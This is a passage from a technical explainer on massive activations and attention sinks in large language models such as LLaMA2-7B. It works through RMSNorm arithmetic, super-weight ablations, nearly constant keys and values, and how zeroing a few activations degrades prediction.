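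Here $N$ is the number of heads, and $W_V^{(n)}$ and $W_O^{(n)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $n$. For later tokens, the same block mixes in value vectors from the rest of the text, in proportions that depend on the input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that the fixed matrix steers first tokens towards the trigger direction before they reach the step-up block.

This also explains how Llama models can detect the first position. They encode position by rotating queries and keys, which has no effect when there is only one key to attend to. The same word later in a text starts from the same embedding, but attention blocks then mix it with other tokens.

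Under causal attention, the first token's hidden state depends on that token alone, so its largest massive activation in LLaMA-2 can take at most 32,000 values, one for each token in the vocabulary. If every input begins with the same BOS token, the value is identical each time, apart from rounding. Causal attention therefore accounts for most of the constancy at the first position. Training still has to produce weights that move the hidden states of different first tokens in the same direction.

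Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the first position to test how many would become spike tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens (99.65%) did. The share was almost the same in LLaMA2-13B, 99.77% in Llama-3-8B, about 98.4% in two Qwen2.5 models and 99.93% in two Qwen3 models. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the exceptions at the first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values. Training had probably updated these embeddings too rarely for the tokens to spike like the others.

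The hidden states of spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B also change as the mechanism predicts. They point in various directions before the step-up block, and their cosine similarity is close to 1 after it.

### How delimiters imitate the first token

A period in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so the argument above doesn't apply to it directly. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, delimiters attend mostly to themselves in many heads, whatever came before. This happens because their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned gains in the early normalization steps, which makes them unusually large after normalization. A delimiter's attention output is therefore again close to a fixed linear function of its own vector, and this function moves it towards the same trigger direction.

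Self-attention alone would make every period a spike token, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first period or newline has massive activations. Wang also finds that first tokens and later tokens develop massive activations through different computational pathways.

In Mistral-7B, spike tokens can affect one another. In an example from *House of Cards*, the massive activations were on the first period and not on the first word. With a BOS token added at the start, the BOS token had massive activations and the period lost them. With the BOS token inserted after the period instead, both tokens had them. This is possibly because a period with a BOS token before it attends partly to that token, and so is no longer isolated enough to reach the trigger direction.

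### Removing the weights behind the value

If a few weights produce the massive activations, deleting those weights should damage the model much as zeroing the activations does. Yu and colleagues tested this with a single weight in LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B. To find it, they ran one prompt through the model and looked for a layer where both the input and the output of $W_{\text{down}}$ contained an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output gives its row. They call this a super weight, though it is not the largest weight in the model.

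They set the super weight to zero and measured perplexity, along with average accuracy on seven sets of questions. For comparison, they zeroed 7,000 of the largest other weights. They also tested removing the super weight while restoring the massive activation to its original value at the layer where it first appears.

| LLaMA-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
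| Original | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| Super weight zeroed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |
| Super weight zeroed, activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.09% |

Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

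Restoring the activation recovered only part of the lost performance. Yu and colleagues report a recovery of about 42% of the lost accuracy, but this figure is doubtful because two of the seven scores after restoration, for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, equal the original model's to two decimal places. Such a match is very unlikely for a model with a perplexity of 721 and may be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%. Loss on WikiText-2 rose from 1.74 to 7.10 nats per token and fell back to 6.58 after restoration, a recovery of only about 10%.

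Yu and colleagues concluded that the super weight acts only partly through the massive activation. One likely reason is that the weight applies to every token, so removing it also changes the same feature dimension in the other tokens, and restoring one activation doesn't repair that. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about massive activations than the direct edits by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, which left all the weights in place.

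Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*) reproduced the damage by zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, between one and six per model. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B it became infinite.

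They also zeroed the two largest weights in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices of five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B. Performance did not change, so large weights are not necessarily important. These five models may still have super weights, because the team did not search them for activation spikes. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples they checked.

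*House of Cards* looks one step earlier in the computation, at the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce the largest intermediate values when the model reads a BOS token, and calls these rows massive weights. The researchers zeroed the top five rows of both matrices in the layer where massive activations begin. These rows contain about 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B's parameters. In a separate test, they kept those rows and zeroed all the others in both matrices. The accuracy figures are averages over the same five tasks that Mingjie Sun and colleagues used, where random guessing gives about 40%.

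| Model | Measure | Original | Top five rows zeroed | Only top five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WikiText perplexity | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| | Mean accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | WikiText perplexity | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 |
| | Mean accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | WikiText perplexity | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 |
| | Mean accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

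Zeroing five rows reduced all three models to guessing on the questions, although perplexity rose much less in Llama-3-8B. Zeroing thousands of other rows in the same block did far less harm, which suggests that producing massive activations is the most important thing this block does. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row of each matrix brought accuracy close to its original level, as expected if a single intermediate number drives the massive activations. The models with 70 billion parameters or more needed about 30 rows.

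## How the stored value becomes an attention bias

In LLaMA2-7B, the attention blocks of layers 3 to 31 take in hidden states that contain massive activations. RMSNorm rescales every hidden state first, so none of these blocks receives a value of 2,557 directly. After this step, a spike token's vector is almost the same in every text, so each attention head computes almost the same key and value from it each time.

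### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

Suppose that a hidden state has the average values of the first token in LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 in one dimension and −1,507 in another, and that each of the other 4,094 entries has a magnitude of 0.2. The two large values supply nearly all of the sum of squares:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4.$$

Before applying its learned gains, RMSNorm divides every entry by 46.4. The large values become 55.1 and −32.5, and an entry of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. In an ordinary token with a root mean square of 0.3, the same 0.2 would become 0.67, about 150 times as much. Shangwen Sun and colleagues prove that no normalized entry can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 64 here, so later blocks receive a vector with two large but bounded entries and thousands that are almost zero.

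The table shows the same calculation for the third and fourth largest values in LLaMA2-7B and for the averages in LLaMA2-13B, which has 5,120 dimensions. All values are magnitudes.

| Values | Before RMSNorm | RMS | After RMSNorm | An entry of 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, average of the two largest | 2,557 and 1,507 | 46.4 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA2-7B, third and fourth largest | 802 and 477 | 14.6 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |
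| LLaMA2-13B, average of the two largest | 1,278 and 788 | 21.0 | 60.9 and 37.6 | 0.010 |

The second row assumes that 802 and 477 belong to the same token. The model has massive activations in two dimensions on each of two tokens, and the four largest values in the example from Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) fill these four places. On average, the two largest values have opposite signs. Within a dimension, the sign should be the same for every spike token because it comes from the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, so the two largest values must be in different dimensions. Both tokens then have the same ratio only if 2,622 is paired with 1,547 and 802 with 477. The smaller pair most likely belongs to the period or newline, which aligns less well with the trigger direction because its attention output also includes other tokens.

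Normalization removes the difference in size between the two spike tokens, and their pairs of values differ in direction by only about 0.2 degrees. It also reduces variation between texts. If both values on a token rise by 5.5%, the normalized vector doesn't change, but if only the larger one rises by 5.5%, the vector turns by about 1.3 degrees and its two values become 55.9 and −31.2.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues plotted these steps for layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B. After normalization, both spike tokens appeared as sparse vectors with two non-zero entries. The researchers saw the same effect in Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm. There, the normalized vectors for the word "Who" and a newline were extremely similar. In both models, a few massive activations determine almost the whole denominator, so normalization shrinks the ordinary entries to nearly zero. Zeroing those activations would make the denominator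 small, so changing only a few values would change the input that every later attention block receives from the token.

### Why the keys and values are nearly constant

A head's key matrix has one row per feature dimension, and a token's key is the sum of these rows, weighted by the token's normalized entries. For an ordinary token, thousands of rows contribute. For a spike token, two rows supply almost everything. If $a$ and $b$ are the two dimensions, and $w^K$ and $w^V$ are rows of the key and value matrices with the learned gains folded in, then

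$$k^* \approx 55.1\, w^K_a - 32.5\, w^K_b, \qquad v^* \approx 55.1\, w^V_a - 32.5\, w^V_b.$$

The rows are fixed parameters and the two coefficients barely change between texts, so $k^*$ and $v^*$ barely change either. This holds for any word that becomes a spike token in first position, because RMSNorm removes nearly everything that distinguished it from other words. Shangwen Sun and colleagues therefore call massive activations "implicit parameters".

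Every head has its own matrices and so its own $k^*$ and $v^*$. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads in each of the 29 layers that read massive activations, so two massive activations on the first token produce 928 nearly constant key-value pairs.

Llama models rotate each key according to its token's position. The first token is always in the same position, so its rotated key stays constant, but the rotated key of a period depends on where the period occurs. The models do not rotate values, so both spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B have nearly the same $v^*$ in a given head.

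The approximation ignores the other 4,094 dimensions. If their root mean square is 0.3 before normalization, their combined length after normalization is about 0.4 on the first token, compared with 64 for the whole vector. On the second spike token it is about 1.3, so a period keeps slightly more of its own content than the first word does.

### How heads direct attention to that key

The score between a query and a key depends on their lengths and the angle between them:

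$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\| \cos(q,k).$$

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B, a spike token, received high attention scores because the cosine between its key and the query was much larger than for other keys. The token's hidden state was much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values were much shorter than average, so the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small.

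RMSNorm gives all tokens the same length before applying the learned gains, so the short keys must come from the gains and the matrices. Either the two rows that form $k^*$ are small, or they partly cancel each other.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute the large cosine to the separation between $k^*$ and ordinary keys. The keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions (LLaMA2-7B has 128 per head), which leaves plenty of room to separate $k^*$ from ordinary keys. In a sink head, which gives much of its attention to a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to $k^*$ than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries are no closer to $k^*$ than to ordinary keys, and attention depends more on what the tokens mean.

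Their illustration compares one head of each kind using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a page and keeps close neighbours together. t-SNE doesn't preserve larger distances reliably, so the plots are weak evidence for this explanation. A training experiment by Shangwen Sun and colleagues gives better support. They trained versions of a model with about 7 billion parameters, using different numbers of dimensions per head. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave more than 30% of its attention, on average, to at least one token in the first half of the text. The share of sink heads rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% with 128.

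Larger heads also gave these models more total attention capacity, which could have caused the increase. The team therefore ran a second series in which the number of heads multiplied by their size stayed fixed. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11.0% were sink heads, compared with 46.0% for 32 heads of 128 dimensions. Head size thus matters even when total capacity does not change, as one would expect if a head needs enough dimensions to separate the two kinds of key.

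*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a similar geometry in the first layer of a language model, where queries were nearly perpendicular to every key except the BOS token's. Massive activations do not yet exist in that layer, but the BOS token has its own fixed embedding, so its key can be distinctive and constant from the start. An ordinary first word has no such embedding, so it needs massive activations, or something equivalent, to get a distinctive and constant key.

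Gu and colleagues also tested inputs in which the first token could not stand out. They measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average for three kinds of input: ordinary text, random tokens and one token repeated many times.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |
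| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |

Random text hardly affects the sink in the two LLaMA models, so the sink cannot depend on a meaningful first word. Repeating a single token removes the sink because the average of identical value vectors is that same vector. Attention therefore returns the same output at every position, so all the tokens develop the same hidden state, including the massive activations. Their keys differ only by rotation, and attention spreads out among them. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each embedding, so its first token is still distinguishable and most of the sink remains.

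### From scores to attention weights

Mingjie Sun and colleagues plotted the attention scores in LLaMA2-7B, averaged over the heads of each layer, for an exam question about machine learning. From layer 3 onwards, attention was mostly on the two spike tokens. Scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while scores with a spike token's key were slightly positive. In LLaMA2-70B, the digit "2" in a copyright notice had massive activations and also attracted substantial attention. Because this is an unusual location for massive activations, the result suggests that the attention pattern does not depend on the first position alone.

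A small positive score can be enough to win most of the attention, as a toy example shows. Suppose that a token can attend to one spike token with a score of 2 and to 100 ordinary tokens with scores of −3. (These scores are invented and do not come from a model.) The spike token's weight is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 100\,e^{-3}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 4.98} \approx 0.60.$$

The spike token gets about 60% of the attention, and each ordinary token gets about 0.4%. If one of the ordinary tokens matches the query well and its score rises to 2, the spike token's share drops to about 37%, although its own score hasn't changed. The spike token's share also falls as the text gets longer. With the original scores, it would be 94% among 10 ordinary tokens and 13% among 1,000. In real models, Gu and colleagues found that the proportion of heads with a first-token sink also tended to fall as texts became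 longer.

### Separating the bias from the rest of the output

Since the output of an attention head is a weighted average of value vectors, it divides into a part from the spike tokens and a part from all the others. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the output at token $k$ into these two sums:

$$\mathrm{output}_k = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} p_{k,j}\, v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{T}} p_{k,j}\, v_j,$$

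where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens on which attention concentrates, $p_{k,j}$ is the attention weight that token $k$ gives to token $j$, and both sums include only tokens up to $k$. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $\mathcal{T}$ contains "Summer" and the first period.

They plotted both parts for LLaMA2-7B. The part from the spike tokens was nearly identical at every later token in the sentence, so they concluded that it serves as an additive bias. They then looked at layers 3, 15 and 30 on four more prompts, each consisting of two very short sentences. Within each layer, the part from the spike tokens looked very similar across the prompts. They compared the plots by eye and did not measure how similar the vectors are.

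The near-constant value vector makes the decomposition simpler. Let $m_k$ be the total attention that token $k$ gives to spike tokens, and let $u_k$ be the weighted average of the other value vectors, with weights rescaled to sum to one. Because both spike tokens have nearly the same value $v^*$, the head's output is

$$\mathrm{output}_k \approx m_k\, v^* + (1 - m_k)\, u_k.$$

How a head divides its attention between the two spike tokens therefore makes little difference, and only the total $m_k$ matters.

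More attention to spike tokens (a larger $m_k$) adds more of $v^*$ and also shrinks the contribution of all the other tokens, which the bias in a linear layer does not do. When a head gives 60% of its attention to spike tokens, it multiplies the content from the rest of the text by 0.4. Adding the constant vector and shrinking the other contributions are separate effects, and either could be the reason a model needs massive activations.

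### How large is the constant vector?

If $v^*$ were exactly zero, spike tokens would add nothing and would only reduce the other tokens' contributions. Researchers have often found $v^*$ to be small. Besides Gu and colleagues' result for LLaMA3-8B, Su and colleagues list evidence of very small sink values in BERT, vision models, Llama and OLMo. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports small sink values across architectures and model sizes, and attributes them to training with softmax attention rather than to a particular tokenizer or dataset.

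Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured much stronger "read-blindness" in value matrices than in key matrices, which offers a partial explanation. A head in such a model could detect a spike token by its key but receive little from its value.

A small value vector can still make up much of a head's output when the other values average out. In the toy example, let each ordinary value vector have length 1 and be perpendicular to the others, and let $v^*$ have length 0.1. The 100 ordinary tokens, each weighted at 0.4%, then add up to a vector of length $0.004 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.04$. The spike token contributes a vector of length $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, which is the larger part of the output. Ordinary value vectors are often more aligned than this, so a real sink's share may be smaller.

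Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token moves the output in the direction it finally takes. They define the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ at token $i$ as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. The contributions sum to one, like attention weights, but some can be negative. In two randomly chosen heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received a large share of the attention and contributed very little to the output.

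They also found that the first token's value vectors tend to point against those of other tokens. They conclude that sinks actively suppress information, whereas earlier researchers described them as passive places to put unneeded attention. "Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention" reports the same opposition but calls it slight. Even slight opposition can add up over many tokens. If $v^*$ has a cosine of −0.05 with each of 100 mutually perpendicular value vectors of equal length, its cosine with their sum is −0.5.

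Deleting the value vector tests more directly whether it matters. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes a test that sets the first token's value to zero after the model has computed and stored its keys and values. The attention weights stay the same, so the edit removes $m_k v^*$ but keeps the factor $1-m_k$. The test covers either all heads or only those that give the first token more than 75% of their attention. The paper interprets the results as confirming that, in the strongest sink heads, the value carries no useful meaning and mainly lets the head absorb unneeded attention. In these heads, the sink would help by taking attention away from other tokens rather than by adding its vector.

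This may not apply to every sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sink with a large value vector can dominate the output at many positions, so only some sinks noticeably change the hidden states. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes two uses of sinks. In one, the sink's value is close to zero and the head uses the sink to do nothing. If such a head attends only to the sink, its output is $v^*$, so it can leave the hidden state unchanged only if $v^*$ is zero. In the other, called broadcast, the value keeps a normal size and carries information from one token to all the others. A two-layer model trained on a broadcast task developed sinks of this kind.

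### A constant vector in varying amounts

The claim that spike tokens supply a constant bias means that both the vector $v^*$ and the amount $m_k$ are constant. The measurements strongly support the claim about $v^*$, because the hidden states of spike tokens are nearly parallel and so give each head almost the same vector for every text.

The second claim has much weaker support. Mingjie Sun and colleagues' plots show nearly equal amounts from one token to the next, but only in very short prompts. With so few other tokens to attend to, many heads would give most of their attention to spike tokens, and $m_k$ would vary little. We can't tell from these plots whether the amount stays constant in a text of 4,096 tokens.

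The sink's share of attention, $m_k$, probably varies with the query, because softmax shares depend on all the scores, and the scores depend on the query. "A Unifying View of Attention Sinks" describes heads that do useful work for some queries and are shut off for others, which requires $m_k$ to be low when the head is working and high when it is off. The broadcast model is consistent with this, since its update was close to rank one, so nearly the same vector reached every token but the amount could differ. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that sinks act as input-dependent gates.

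A whole layer adds up the contributions of its heads. With 32 heads, the spike tokens' total contribution to the hidden state of token $k$ is

$$b_k \approx \sum_{n=1}^{32} m_k^{(n)}\, v^{*(n)} W_O^{(n)},$$

where $W_O^{(n)}$ is the output matrix of head $n$. All the vectors in this sum are nearly constant, but each has its own varying weight. The total can therefore change from token to token, although it always remains a combination of the same 32 vectors.

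With an explicit KV bias, the query also determines how much attention the learned key receives, and so how much of the learned value enters the output. The comparison between massive activations and explicit attention biases therefore requires a constant key and value, but not a constant $m_k$. The keys and values of spike tokens are very nearly constant.

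## Why removing a few activations can destroy prediction

Massive activations give each spike token a nearly constant key $k^*$ and a nearly constant value $v^*$ in every later attention head, and zeroing removes both. The heads lose a constant vector from their output, and most of their attention, which had gone to the spike token, shifts to other tokens. Arithmetic shows how such a small edit can affect the whole network, and experiments on several models confirm some of the steps. It is less clear why the redirected attention should ruin the predictions.

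### How the edit changes a whole vector

Split the first token's hidden state in LLaMA2-7B into $h_{\text{big}}$, which holds the two massive activations, and $h_{\text{rest}}$, which holds the other 4,094 entries. Leaving out the learned gains, RMSNorm produces

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_{\text{big}} + h_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\|h_{\text{big}}\|^2 + \|h_{\text{rest}}\|^2}} \quad\text{before zeroing, and}\quad \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_{\text{rest}}}{\|h_{\text{rest}}\|} \quad\text{after it.}$$

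Every ordinary entry of the token therefore grows by the factor

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\|h_{\text{big}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{rest}}\|^2}}.$$

The average values of 2,557 and −1,507 give $h_{\text{big}}$ a length of about 2,968. If $h_{\text{rest}}$ has a length of 32, which corresponds to a root mean square of 0.5, the factor is about 93. With the massive activations removed, an entry of 0.2 then becomes 0.4 after normalization instead of 0.004. With a root mean square of 0.3, the factor would be about 155. For the first token in LLaMA2-13B, a root mean square of 0.5 gives a factor of about 42.

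The normalized vector still has a length of 64, but its direction has changed by 89.4 degrees, so later blocks receive a vector that has almost nothing in common with the one they received during training. By comparison, zeroing a single entry of 0.2 in an ordinary token of length 32 turns the vector by about 0.4 degrees. This helps explain why Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw no damage when they zeroed median-sized activations.

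The same formula shows what would happen if an experimenter shrank both massive activations instead of removing them.

| Share of both values kept | Length of $h_{\text{big}}$ | Turn of the normalized vector | Growth of ordinary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,968 | 0° | 1 |
| 25% | 742 | 1.9° | 4 |
| 10% | 297 | 5.5° | 10 |
| 1% | 30 | 46.5° | 68 |
| 0% | 0 | 89.4° | 93 |

Shrinking the values by 90% barely changes the vector's direction, and most of the change comes from removing the remaining 10%. If prediction depends mainly on the direction of the normalized vector, LLaMA2-7B should tolerate a large reduction in these values and then fail quite suddenly as they approach zero. This expectation comes from the arithmetic, and its main assumption is the length of 32.

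### How the damage reaches other tokens

The edit at first changes only the spike token, then affects other tokens through attention, starting in layer 3. In each head, the two rows that used to form $k^*$ no longer contribute to the spike token's key, which becomes a sum over the other 4,094 rows. The key now depends on the word and resembles any other token's key, so there is no particular reason for queries to match it.

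In the earlier toy example, a spike token with a score of 2 received 60% of the attention, and 100 ordinary tokens with scores of −3 shared the rest. If zeroing lowers the spike token's score to −3, its share drops to 1%, and the ordinary tokens' combined share rises from 40% to 99%. Their scores haven't changed, so their shares relative to each other stay the same. The head returns the same blend of their values, but about 2.5 times as strong.

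Zeroing the massive activations changes the output of a head that gave a share $m$ of its attention to spike tokens from $m\,v^* + (1-m)\,u$ to roughly $u$, where $u$ is the weighted average of the other values. The contribution of the ordinary tokens grows by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, which is 1.4 when $m$ is 30%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. The attention sinks that Gu and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B suggest that zeroing would affect most heads.

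A larger attention output matters because the block adds it to the token's hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has a length of 32 and an attention block normally adds a perpendicular update of length 2. This update turns the hidden state by 3.6 degrees. An update ten times as long turns it by 32 degrees.

The ordinary tokens leave layer 3 with altered hidden states, so layer 4 computes altered queries, keys and values. Layer 4 has also lost its attention sink, so its heads add their own excess to the hidden states. In LLaMA2-7B this repeats for 29 layers.

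### Which steps have measurements behind them

*The curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the link between a massive activation and attention in GPT-2 Small. The BOS token's largest activation in this model is in dimension 447. The researcher scaled it up and down in steps of 0.1 after the normalization, so the other entries of the vector stayed the same. Scaling it up increased attention to the BOS token in 99.9% of head and position combinations in layers 4 to 11, and scaling it down decreased it.

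If the normalized activation changes by $\varepsilon$, the score of a query $q$ changes by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\varepsilon\; q \cdot w^K_{447}}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $w^K_{447}$ is the row of the key matrix for that dimension. A consistent increase requires nearly all queries to have a positive dot product with this row, and the post shows that they do from layer 4 onwards. The main test used one short prompt, but a longer prompt gave a similar pattern of queries, and scaling up the massive activation also raised attention to the BOS token in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. These are small changes around the normal value, so they show the direction of the effect and not what happens when the activation disappears.

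Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, went further. They prevented massive activations from forming on the BOS token by removing the update that a feed-forward block adds to it:

$$x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell+1)} \leftarrow x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{BOS}}).$$

Applying this to the first layer of LLaMA3-8B reduced the share of attention heads with a sink on the BOS token from 85–100% to zero, at the usual 30% threshold. The norm of the BOS token's hidden state, normally at least 100 times that of other tokens, stayed within a factor of two of theirs.

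This edit is broader than zeroing the massive activations, because it removes everything the block writes to the token. In a second experiment, on Pythia 410M, the team clipped the largest value at various limits. Attention to the BOS token generally fell as the limit tightened, although less predictably than their other measurements. They also mention models in which sinks persist after the feed-forward update is removed, so sinks don't depend on massive activations in every model.

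Two further results connect the loss of a sink with worse performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that process audio and video as well as text. The researchers zeroed the largest dimension of the sink tokens' keys, which substantially reduced attention to these tokens across layers. Both models they tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN2+, then scored lower on two benchmarks. Changing the keys directly isolates the effect of losing this attention much better than zeroing massive activations does.

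Shi and colleagues found that completely removing the sink always lowered performance, while moderately weakening it improved overall results. So even when a model performs worse without a sink, the normal amount of attention on it may not be the best amount.

The effect of losing the constant vector is harder to assess. Experiments in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggest that the sink's value hardly matters in heads with very strong sinks. But the omni-modal study describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias, and reports better performance after strengthening the part of each head's output along the sink's value vector. The output was then rescaled to its original length, so the gain came from a change in direction. The constant vector may be useful in some heads and negligible in others.

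### Do the late blocks misfire?

Zeroing could also do harm near the end of the network, where the step-down blocks that Shangwen Sun and colleagues identified normally cancel the massive activations. If one of these blocks still added −2,557 and +1,507 after an experimenter had zeroed the originals, it would create new massive activations with the opposite signs.

No one appears to have tested this possibility directly, but the mechanism makes it unlikely. The step-down block is a feed-forward block with the same kind of trigger as the step-up block. In an intact model, it receives the sparse vector that RMSNorm makes from the massive activations. After zeroing, it receives an ordinary dense vector, which probably doesn't match the trigger well enough to produce a large output.

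The ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues offers weak support, since the BOS token's hidden state in LLaMA3-8B stayed close in length to those of other tokens. A misfire in the step-down block would have made it much longer. However, that block is the last one in this model, so a measurement taken before the end of the network would miss the misfire.

Even a misfire could explain little of the damage. In LLaMA3-8B, no attention block follows the step-down block, so a wrong value on the first token could not reach any other token. In LLaMA2-7B, only the attention block of layer 32 could spread it. The prediction at the first token would suffer, but it is only one prediction in a text of 4,096 tokens. Its loss would have to rise by almost 29,000 nats to raise the average loss by 7 nats per token, as zeroing did in LLaMA2-13B. Most of the damage must therefore arise in earlier layers, where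 later tokens can still attend to the altered first token.

### Sinks as a limit on mixing

One possible explanation is that without these activations, attention mixes too much information between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers makes the hidden states alike, so the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that attention sinks prevent this, because a head that attends to a sink with a small value vector adds little to the hidden state.

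A simplified calculation shows why a small excess per layer can matter. Write the hidden state of each token as $\bar{x} + \delta_i$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average over all tokens and $\delta_i$ is what distinguishes token $i$. Suppose that attention without a sink would add 20% of $\bar{x}$ to every token in each layer, and that a sink with a share $m$ reduces this to $0.2\,(1-m)$. The distinguishing parts stay the same while the common part grows:

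$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \big(1 + 0.2\,(1-m)\big)\,\bar{x}.$$

Over 29 layers, the common part grows by a factor of 1.8 when 90% of attention is on the sink, and by a factor of about 200 when there is no sink. Without the sink, a difference that began as large as the common part therefore ends up at 0.5% of the common part's size. The effect is weaker in real networks because RMSNorm limits the size of each block's input and the value matrices change what the block copies.

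Barbero and colleagues tested whether sinks limit the spread of information by changing the second token of a text and measuring how far the change spread in Gemma 7B. The change affected other tokens less when the text began with a BOS token, which served as a sink. This supports the idea, but removing a BOS token is different from zeroing massive activations, because in many models the ordinary word that now comes first becomes a sink.

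Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when a token spreads its attention more widely. Mixing scores were about 0.70 to 0.75 in early layers and fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 when massive activations appeared. They also selected prompts with strong and weak sinks from 20,000 web texts and compared them. In Pythia 410M, sink strength differed between these prompts in the middle and last layers, while early mixing was nearly the same. The sink's share $m$ therefore varies with the text, as expected if the sink regulates how much heads mix.

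*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the others.

RMSNorm may explain how massive activations could do this. They keep most of the sink word's own content out of the value that other tokens receive from it. They also make the sink token itself hard to change. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a hidden state of length 2,968 by only 0.02 degrees, compared with 1.8 degrees for one of length 32. This resistance to change can matter for a period token in the middle of a text, but not for the first token, which receives nothing from other tokens.

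The paper also reports that removing the sink token's value vector can restore attention sinks even when massive activations are completely suppressed. This suggests that massive activations support sinks by keeping the value harmless as well as by producing a distinctive key, since the key alone would not explain why removing the value restores the sinks. Without massive activations, a token that attracts 60% of a head's attention would pass its own content to every later token. Deleting the value also prevents this, so the token can serve as a sink again.

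*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result that fits this interpretation. Adding a gate to the values, which lets a network reduce a value without massive activations, made the massive activations vanish while the sinks remained. However, restoring the sinks does not necessarily restore the predictions. Connecting this result to the collapse after zeroing would require measuring perplexity with and without the sink's value in a model whose massive activations have been zeroed.

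### Massive activations and compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link massive activations to another property of the middle layers, the compression of hidden states. Put the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of the matrix is

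$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly everything, and this is what the team calls compression. They prove that one very long row is enough to cause it. If $M$ is the squared length of the BOS token's hidden state, $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the others align with it, then

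$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \geq \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

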